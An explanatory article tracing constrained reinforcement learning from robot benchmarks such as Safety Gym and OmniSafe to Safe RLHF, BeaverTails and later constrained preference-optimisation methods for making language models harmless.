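# Safe reinforcement learning as a route into language model alignment

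## What is safe reinforcement learning, and where did the Peking University group start?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. An agent, a program that controls something such as a robot or a car, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning, or constrained RL, adds a second number, the cost, which goes up whenever the agent does something its designers want to limit, such as touching an obstacle. Training then aims to maximize reward while keeping the cost within a set limit. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, PKU-Alignment, built tools for this problem in robot simulations and then applied the method to language models.

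The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, plus one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold d. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average and C(π) for the total cost it runs up on average. Both totals usually discount later steps by a factor γ slightly below 1. With a single cost, the task is:

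maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

More reward is always better, but there is no benefit to reducing the cost further once it is below its threshold. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still produce some very bad episodes if enough good ones balance them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, mentions stricter variants that limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost over the worst outcomes, or the cost in each state. Nearly all the algorithms described below use the average over all episodes.

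### How training finds the price of a collision

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In an invented example, the car can drive fast, earning 10 per trip with 0.3 collisions on average, or slowly, earning 6 with 0.05. The designer will accept at most 0.1 collisions per trip on average.

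In ordinary RL the designer has to fix the fine before training starts. With a fine of 5, half the value of a fast trip, fast driving is still worth 10 − 5 × 0.3 = 8.5 after fines, and slow driving only 6 − 5 × 0.05 = 5.75. The car therefore learns to drive fast and has three times as many collisions as the designer allowed. With a fine of 20 it learns to drive slowly (5 against 4) and gives up income that it could have earned within the limit. The two styles tie at a fine of 16, where each is worth 5.2. The best permitted policy is to drive fast on 20% of trips and slowly on the rest, which causes exactly 0.1 collisions per trip and earns 6.8 before fines. The designer could not work out the figure of 16 from the requirement "at most 0.1 collisions" without already knowing how much each style of driving earns and how often it causes collisions.

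Safe RL turns the choice around. The designer picks the limit, and training searches for the fine. The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and after each round of training the algorithm updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − limit))

The fine λ starts at zero, and the step size is 10. The car drives fast and exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the fine rises by 2 each round and reaches 16 after eight rounds. Fast and slow driving are then tied. If the car drives fast once more, the fine rises to 18 and slow driving has the higher reward after the fine. Slow driving comes in 0.05 under the limit, so the fine falls by 0.5 a round and returns to 16 after four rounds, where the cycle repeats. The car therefore drives fast in one round out of five, which is the 20% mixture. Algorithms that alternate like this between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier are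 called primal-dual methods.

The same arithmetic shows that the car breaks the limit in each of the first eight rounds and in one round out of five after that. Smaller steps and a policy that randomises between fast and slow reduce the swings, but the early violations remain, and the randomised policy still drives fast on one trip in five.

Language models learn from people by a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the policy is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to score single responses, typically so that the probability of people preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores. RL then trains the language model to maximise the average score − β × KL, where KL (the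 Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The KL term penalises this drift because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what people compared. Developers commonly fix β in advance, much like the fixed fine above, and a single score must represent everything people want from a response, including harmlessness. Safe RLHF, the Peking University group's best-known method, gives harmlessness its own cost and multiplier.

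### Constrained Policy Optimization

A robot that learns on a factory floor beside people needs to respect its cost limit during training, not just afterwards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. Its algorithm, CPO, collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to estimate how small changes to the policy would alter reward and cost. It considers only policies inside a "trust region", those whose KL divergence from the current policy is below a small number δ. Within that region, it chooses the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost under the threshold. If no such change exists, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. CPO also uses multipliers, but it computes them afresh at each update, whereas a primal-dual method keeps its multiplier from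 the previous update and adjusts it slightly.

What CPO offers in return is a bound on how badly one update can break the limit:

cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. The bound shrinks as δ does, so smaller steps are safer. The bound is loose, however, because dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error term by 10,000 when γ is 0.99. It also applies to the exact update, which the algorithm only approximates in practice.

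Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost to the limit and mostly held it there. A primal-dual baseline usually ended up within the limit but overshot and undershot it on the way. In one task its cost spiked around iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier very high, at 1,000, prevented violations in the simplest environments but could badly reduce the reward. They also tried fixed penalties, with results like those in the driving example. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies with massive costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced ones that never learned to earn any reward.

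### Safety Gym and the case for constraints

Two years later Achiam, by then at OpenAI, joined Alex Ray and Dario Amodei in proposing constrained RL as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without making unacceptable errors. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints are the natural way to do it. Engineers already write safety requirements as hazards to avoid. A rule such as "do not strike a human" also carries over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. Ray and colleagues did not argue for CPO or any other particular algorithm.

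They also anticipated an objection. Somebody has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can be as dangerous as a mistake in the reward, so constraints might only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. They answered that the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can also be used to learn a cost function. OpenAI listed combining constrained RL with human preferences among the open problems that interested it most, and Safe RLHF attempts that combination.

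To let researchers compare methods, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments in which a robot crosses a cluttered floor. Three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") each face three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Each combination comes with two densities of obstacles, making 18 constrained environments. Nine more have no hazards, so researchers can check separately whether an algorithm can do the task at all. Each time step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 such steps per 1,000-step episode. They measured the final policy's reward and cost, and also the average cost per step over all of training, because harm done during learning matters too.

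They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO. These versions simply add the kind of adjustable multiplier described above. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
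| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods, which use a simple multiplier, roughly kept to the limit, while CPO did not. CPO earned more reward, but the paper ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. The Lagrangian methods earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward, and almost nothing on the four-legged robot.

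The reversal of the 2017 result deserves some caution, because Ray and colleagues used three random seeds, tuned the settings by hand, and left out part of the original CPO, a learned predictor of failure that made the constraint stricter. In the 2017 experiments, that predictor had almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. But CPO had come close to the limit there even without it, so the harder environments probably explain much of the gap. Either way, researchers now had another reason to prefer the method that was much easier to program.

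### From several agents to shared tools

Yang came to this field from multi-agent RL, in which several agents learn at once and each agent's results depend on what the others do. His Peking University staff profile, *Yaodong Yang*, lists his subjects as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems. It also lists a doctorate at University College London and a post at King's College London before he returned to China.

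Safety is harder to ensure with several agents because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. The paper extends the CMDP to a "constrained Markov game", in which all agents share one reward and each has its own costs and limits. Yang was the corresponding author, but his co-authors worked in Munich, Oxford, London and Shanghai, so the paper was more an international collaboration than a product of the Peking group.

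Their main algorithm, MACPO, extends CPO to this setting. The agents update their policies one after another in random order, and each takes account of the changes made before its turn. The method relies on an upper bound on each agent's cost, one part of which depends on the agent's own new policy, while the other grows with how far all the agents' policies have moved. As long as each policy changes only a little at a time, each agent can control its own costs without predicting what the others will do. Later agents work with a slightly tighter limit to leave room for the earlier agents' changes. In the idealised version, the reward never falls and every cost limit holds at every iteration.

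The neural-network version is again an approximation. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe multi-agent RL that uses MACPO as a baseline, notes that sampling error and local approximations mean there is no guarantee for any single run of the policy. Gu and colleagues also built a Lagrangian version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and tested it and MACPO on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. Both soon brought costs to about zero, while three unconstrained algorithms largely violated the limits. No algorithm ever earned more reward than HAPPO, one of the unconstrained three. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, another good result for the simple multiplier. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Yang co-wrote, calls MACPO the first safe multi-agent algorithm that works without a model of its surroundings, and describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as quicker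 and easier to implement but without a hard guarantee.

The group in Beijing then put much of its effort into infrastructure. OpenAI's Safety Gym connected to the MuJoCo physics simulator through a software interface that received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly and added new robots, tasks that the agent must solve from camera images alone, and multi-agent tasks, including some with a pair of robotic hands. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 single-agent and multi-agent safe-RL algorithms, each written in a single file to make it easier to follow. They ran these algorithms across 54 environments.

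The same group built OmniSafe for a different purpose, to let researchers change one part of a safe-RL experiment and reuse the rest (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Besides running the algorithm, an experiment has to collect episodes, scale actions, reset the simulation and record costs. *OmniSafe* separates these tasks with two kinds of component. An Adapter connects the algorithm to the environment and gives every algorithm the same interface, whether it learns from live interaction or from stored data. A Wrapper adds a single feature, such as action scaling, that a researcher can plug in or take out. Somebody with a new idea for updating the multiplier can therefore write only that part. Researchers can also change the formulation of the problem by replacing the Adapter, for example to move from an ordinary CMDP to Sauté RL, a method that tells the agent how much of its safety budget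 is left.

OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* lists 35 algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and methods that learn from a fixed dataset. A user starts a training run by naming an algorithm and an environment, so comparing two methods can require changing only one word. The project's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, explains how to add a new environment without changing the source code. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* provides the settings, scripts and raw data needed to reproduce its benchmark results.

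OmniSafe was written partly because OpenAI had not maintained its 2019 code, which depended on an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. OmniSafe now shows signs of becoming outdated too. When OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, checked the repository on 19 June 2026, the code had last changed on 17 March 2025, and the site warned of possible conflicts with newer software. SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment* also lists the last commit as a year old, although it still describes the project as actively developed and lists one new issue and one proposed change within a month. OmniSafe remains a sound place to study and compare the classic algorithms, but newcomers will probably need to make some repairs. The group has turned its attention to large language models. On its GitHub page, PKU-Alignment still pins OmniSafe, Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO beside Safe RLHF, but it describes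 itself as a team working on the alignment of those models.

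## How does Safe RLHF turn harmlessness into a constraint, and what did it achieve?

Safe RLHF applies the adjustable fine from the driving example to a language model. The reward model scores only how helpful each response is, and a separate cost model scores how harmful it is. Yang's group released the method in 2023, along with the human judgements it depends on.

### BeaverTails

The group paid people to measure harm in text because it is a matter of judgement, unlike collisions, which a robot simulator can count automatically. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took provocative questions from public datasets, chiefly one that Anthropic had built by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, wrote several answers to each question, and about 70 crowdworkers judged them.

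The workers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial politics, misinformation about ethics, law and safety, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because the workers judged the pair as a whole, one with a dangerous question could still count as safe if the answer defused the danger.

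Next, the workers ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If somebody asks how to make methamphetamine, an accurate recipe ranks high for helpfulness but at the bottom for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

The larger of two releases contains 333,963 safety judgements and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety judgements cover 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, each labelled by more than three workers on average. Workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. They agreed less often on which of two answers was more helpful (62.39%) or more harmless (60.91%). These rankings are noisy, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their workers came from similar cultural backgrounds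 and that some categories, such as child abuse, had few examples.

### How the cost model finds zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the way usual for RLHF, so only the differences between its scores matter. Adding 5 to every score would change none of its predictions. That is harmless when the aim is simply to get more reward, but a constraint needs a fixed point on the scale where "too harmful" begins. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, supplied that point by adding the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a pair in which w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one:

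loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) × C(w)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

C is the cost the model assigns to a response, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The comparison term gets smaller as the cost of the more harmful response rises further above the cost of the other. The two sign terms get smaller as the costs of unsafe responses rise above zero and the costs of safe ones fall below it.

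If the model gives an unsafe response a cost of +2 and a safe one a cost of −1, the comparison term is −log σ(3) = 0.049 and the sign terms are −log σ(2) = 0.127 and −log σ(1) = 0.313, for a total of 0.489. Adding 5 to both costs makes them +7 and +4. The comparison term is still 0.049, but the safe response's sign term rises to 4.018 because its cost is now positive. The total rises to 4.068, and training pushes the costs back down.

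In the sign terms, each safety label acts as one more comparison, against a hypothetical response that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. This works because the probability that people would find a response with cost C more harmful than the borderline one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C).

Dai and colleagues tested how much the safety labels helped by training a cost model on the first round's rankings alone. It ranked pairs correctly 69.5% of the time but predicted whether a response was labeled safe or unsafe with only 55.4% accuracy, so its scores gave no usable threshold between the two. Adding the loss terms that use the safety labels raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%. In the two later rounds, accuracy on the safety labels fell to about 85%, perhaps because the improved language model produced fewer blatantly harmful responses.

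### From every response to the average response

The goal that Dai and colleagues began with is strict:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

Here R is the reward model's score. A language model gives some probability to a vast number of responses, and training sees only a sample of them, so RL has no straightforward way to enforce this. They replaced it with an expectation constraint:

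maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to (the average of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0

In this formula d is a safety margin and the limit on average cost is −d, whereas in the CMDP d was the limit itself. The preprint *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports a limit of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A larger margin makes harmful responses rarer but does not rule them out, because the limit applies only to the average.

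Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a contest between the policy and the multiplier λ:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ × J_C

J_C is positive when the policy breaks the limit and negative when it is inside. Like other primal-dual methods, the algorithm alternates between the two sides:

- policy step: change the policy to increase the average of (R − λ × C) / (1 + λ)
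- multiplier step: new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × J_C)

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 1 each counts for half, and at λ = 4 reward counts for 20% and cost for 80%. Without the division, a rising λ would also make the policy's updates larger. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so the factor of 1 + λ cancels out and the penalty keeps the same strength as λ changes.

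Safe RLHF changes the multiplier λ by a percentage that grows with λ, whereas the driving example added a fixed multiple of the violation. With the learning rate α at 0.04 and the average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.08, while a multiplier of 5 rises to 7.46. The multiplier can approach zero but never reach it. Because the true average cost can't be computed, the method uses a moving average of recent costs.

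This method is close to the PPO-Lagrangian of Safety Gym. The main difference is that both scores come from networks trained on human judgements. The networks give each score only once, at the end of a response.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

The team started from its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, partly because the model gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts and so had plenty of room to improve. They ran the process three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model answered prompts, crowdworkers labelled the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before training the policy.

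On the team's evaluation set, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The team also compared the models' helpfulness and harmlessness using Elo ratings, the system chess uses to turn wins and losses into points. With human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means a judge would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

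One red-team prompt asked for a program to judge by race whether someone was a good government official. Beaver-v1 wrote it, but Beaver-v3 refused and explained why. The first two rounds of training mostly reduced cost, and the third mostly raised reward while keeping the great majority of responses below zero cost, as one would expect from a method that stops giving up reward for extra safety once the cost limit is met.

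These were strong results for 2023, but they came from a 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier safety training. Meta had already released Llama 2, the successor to the model Alpaca was built on, and Dai and colleagues expected that switching to it would improve performance. The 2.45% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often current systems misbehave.

### How much of this did the multiplier do?

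The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% came from the whole programme, of which the multiplier was one part. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training mix. These made up 464 of 4,893 prompts in round two and 636 of 5,550 in round three. Each round also used fresh labels and new scoring models. Dai and colleagues report no three-round control that used the same extra prompts with ordinary RLHF or a fixed weight on cost, so it is unclear from the headline result how much the constraint contributed.

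The evaluation was also similar to the training. The team found no existing evaluation set that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it built one from prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts held back from public datasets, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Beaver-v3 therefore faced new examples of attacks that its training had already covered. The judges came from the project's own crowdworkers, whom the team had selected for agreeing with the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The method handled only single-turn conversations, with one question and one answer, so the results do not cover attacks that build up over several messages.

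A separate experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of the adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues kept the same reward and cost models but trained language models on a fixed score, R − ν × C, where R is the reward, C is the cost, and the weight ν was set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

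This is good evidence that adapting the multiplier helps, with two reservations. The grid of fixed weights has a gap between 2 and 5, and a well-chosen fixed weight might match the adaptive multiplier, just as a fixed fine close to 16 would have worked in the driving example. The fixed score as written also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so the KL penalty may have constrained the two methods to different degrees. Even if some fixed weight did equally well, the adaptive method would still have a practical advantage, because it finds a workable weight in one training run instead of seven.

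Ji and colleagues also tested different parts of the method by comparing models trained with the BeaverTails data against Alpaca-7B. They reported the following win rates, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training method | Source of the cost | Multiplier | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Cost model | Adaptive | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 harm classifiers | Classifiers | Adaptive | 74.00% | 64.50% |
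| Average of 14 harm classifiers | Classifiers | Adaptive | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| RLHF with one combined ranking | None | None | 65.07% | 68.64% |

The two classifier methods keep the adaptive multiplier but change the source of the cost. Their lower scores are evidence for the cost model, which learns degrees of harm as well as the border between harmless and harmful responses. The comparison in the bottom row involves changes to the labels, the scoring models and the training objective all at once, so it shows that the combination beat ordinary RLHF in this experiment, but not which component was responsible.

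The case for separate labels rests partly on agreement between annotators. In the Safe RLHF project, crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. This supports the idea that a single question forces people to trade off helpfulness and harm, and that they do so differently. But the gain is modest, and in the larger BeaverTails release, agreement on the separate labels was only 62.39% and 60.91%, about the same as for Safe RLHF's single label. The datasets differ, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they suggest that separating the questions does not guarantee cleaner data.

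### Severity levels and images

The group tried to improve label quality in its next dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, along with 166,800 preference comparisons. They expanded the 14 harm categories to 19, had people and AI label the pairs jointly, and graded harm by severity. Minor harm is brief and can be fixed without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and needs a national or international response.

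A moderation model trained on the severity grades identified unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy and the level of severity with 85%. The constraint did not use these grades. The cost model's training data labeled anything harmful +1 and anything harmless −1, so the threshold at zero treated a minor insult and a plan for mass harm alike. The harmlessness rankings could still give them different costs.

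*PKU-SafeRLHF* also tests how much the data matters. Ji and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a version of Alpaca built from Llama 2. The harmlessness win rate over the original model was 63.8% with BeaverTails and 94.0% with the new dataset. Ordinary RLHF with single labels from the new dataset reached 88.6%, so separate labels and a constraint still helped, but on this model the better data made a far bigger difference. On the oldest of the three models, Safe RLHF was barely ahead of single-label RLHF in harmlessness (86.5% against 86.1%), but it still led by about six points in helpfulness.

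In *Safe RLHF-V*, the group (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They built a matching dataset, BeaverTails-V, and reported improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These figures are again based on win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o, with 0.5 meaning no change. On the BeaverTails-V test, Qwen2-VL-7B rose to 0.689 for safety and 0.720 for helpfulness. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety alone gave it a higher safety score on that test than Safe RLHF-V did (0.957 compared with 0.579), but Safe RLHF-V had the advantage of improving both qualities across every model and benchmark in the study.

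The multiplier was harder to control in models that take images. The ordinary update could make the model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped λ. During training, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while the model became safer, swung up and down as the cost hovered near the limit, and finally fell towards zero. When they repeated the comparison with fixed weights, the results depended heavily on the weight chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive multiplier, win rates for both safety and helpfulness ended near 70% whatever the starting value. This is a second piece of evidence that the adaptive multiplier itself helps, on a different kind of model, though it comes from the same group and again relies on an AI judge.

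Other researchers have mostly adopted the data and the scoring models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used the BeaverTails reward and cost models in place of human judges, relabelling 10,000 examples with their scores and treating those scores as the truth. Liu, Wu and colleagues still used the Beaver reward and cost models in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), to test a new training algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters. They wanted to see whether the algorithm converged, and a convenient, familiar scorer is enough for that. It would be a weaker basis for calling a model safe, because the version of the cost model they used, which Dai and colleagues had trained on data from all three rounds, gave about one response in seven a score with the wrong sign in the original tests.

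## Which skills carry over to language model alignment, and which must be learned anew?

Constrained optimisation carries over most directly, since a researcher who knows safe RL already knows most of the mathematics of Safe RLHF. Much of the work that followed Safe RLHF has dealt with the tendency of primal-dual training to swing back and forth across the constraint limit, a weakness that Achiam and colleagues had already observed in simulated robots in 2017.

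### Why the last model can be the wrong one

In the self-driving example, the best permitted policy appears only as an average over many rounds of training. A developer who ships the latest version gets a car that always drives fast or always drives slowly. To ship the average, the developer would have to keep the version from every round and pick one at random for each trip. For a language model, that means storing many copies of a very large network.

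The swings arise because the policy and the multiplier each respond to where the other one was a moment ago. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a problem that, at its smallest, has just two numbers. One player changes x to raise the product x × y, the other changes y to lower it, and the solution is at zero for both:

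new x = x + αy, new y = y − αx

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with a step size α of 0.1, the pair circles the solution once in 63 updates and ends 1.37 away from it. The average of those 63 positions is only 0.06 away.

RLHF is a little more stable than this because the KL penalty steadies the policy. Nothing steadies the multiplier in the same way, so the usual convergence guarantee for the last model does not apply. Li and colleagues propose an "optimistic" method that predicts the next policy and multiplier, then goes back and updates each one using the predicted value of the other. In the two-number example, this makes the spiral shrink instead of grow, with a distance of about 0.7 after 63 updates.

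Li and colleagues proved that the last policy then converges to the best permitted one, provided the algorithm can set the probability of every response freely. For neural networks, which can't do that, they proved only that the last policy ends up near the optimum. How near depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

### Direct preference optimisation

Other researchers have tried to remove the RL step altogether. Most of them build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the fact that RLHF with a KL penalty has a known best policy:

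π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When people compare two responses to the same prompt, only the difference in reward matters, so Z cancels out. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is:

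loss = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)))

Suppose β is 0.1. If training makes the preferred response twice as likely as it was in the starting model and the rejected response half as likely, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, much like supervised learning.

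Plain DPO has no cost limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) added one in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They used trained reward and cost models to relabel the comparisons according to R − λ × C, ran DPO on the new labels, and then adjusted λ. Their best model had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, against a limit of 0. Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model, had an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of −11.64, so it had given up a lot of helpfulness for safety that the limit did not require. However, the two models had different starting points. The cost of the new model's responses also had a standard deviation of 16.70, so a large share of them must have been unsafe, with a cost above 0, even though the average met the limit.

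Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, did without the reward model as well. They first trained a model π_h with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. Then they trained a second model, π, on harmlessness comparisons, with w now the more harmful response:

loss = −log σ((β/λ) × [log(π_h(w)/π(w)) − log(π_h(l)/π(l))])

The loss falls as the second model makes the more harmful response less likely than the helpful model did. When λ is larger, that change must be bigger to reduce the loss by the same amount.

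In theory, people label new responses as safe or unsafe after every round, and the algorithm uses the labels to update λ. Du and colleagues found this too expensive. They either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or replaced the human labels with the Beaver cost model, which brings back one of the networks they had set out to remove. On PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, their models still scored below Beaver-v3, though the fixed-λ version fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor and Safe RLHF does not. Their guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, so, as with the averaged car, the average can meet the safety limit while an individual model violates it.

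*SafeDPO* goes furthest. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, returned to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, in which every response must be safe. They gave unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces them. In practice this comes down to editing the data:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
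- If both are unsafe, the pair goes in the bin.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining data, with one extra setting, a margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, describes this margin as a heuristic, but Kim and colleagues proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

| Method | Separate scoring models | Multiplier | Training of the language model |
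|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward and cost | Adjusted throughout | RL on fresh responses |
| Constrained DPO | Reward and cost | Adjusted between runs | DPO on relabelled pairs |
| Primal-dual DPO | None, or cost only | Fixed or adjusted | DPO, in two stages |
| SafeDPO | None | None | DPO, once |

According to a summary by Paper Notes, *SafeDPO*, the method produced harmless responses 96.87% of the time on a PKU-SafeRLHF benchmark and trained 25 times faster than Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the method's strictness makes the model more conservative. The promise of zero unsafe responses also holds only for the ideal policy, because a real language model gives every response some probability. Simpler training has not removed the usual problems of learning from a fixed dataset either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Safety Alignment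 via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that safety training with DPO still overfits severely.

SafeDPO has no multiplier to tune, so years of experience with Lagrangian methods are a little less useful there. But the multiplier can also be used without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model frozen. It writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λ × C, where λ is the multiplier.

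To set λ, Chittepu and colleagues sample responses to a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost at each value of λ. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the value that just meets the limit. This avoids swings because the underlying model does not change. The resulting λ solves the average-cost problem for methods that choose among complete responses, but they call it a heuristic for methods that steer the text word by word. Choosing among complete responses worked best in their tests and came close to the fine-tuned models. The calibration can fail if users' prompts differ from those in the small set.

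### Self-play

Multi-agent RL carries over through self-play, in which copies of one model play different roles and learn from the results. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques (2025) criticised the usual process, in which one team finds weaknesses in a finished model and another trains them away. Jaques argued that this keeps turning up the same few weaknesses. If attacker and defender learn together, the defender fixes each weakness as the attacker finds it, so the attacker has to look for new ones.

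Mickel Liu, a co-author of Safe RLHF, and Liwei Jiang led *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a separate classifier judges the exchange. The defender loses points for a harmful answer, and also for refusing a harmless request, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything. This part of the scoring is zero-sum.

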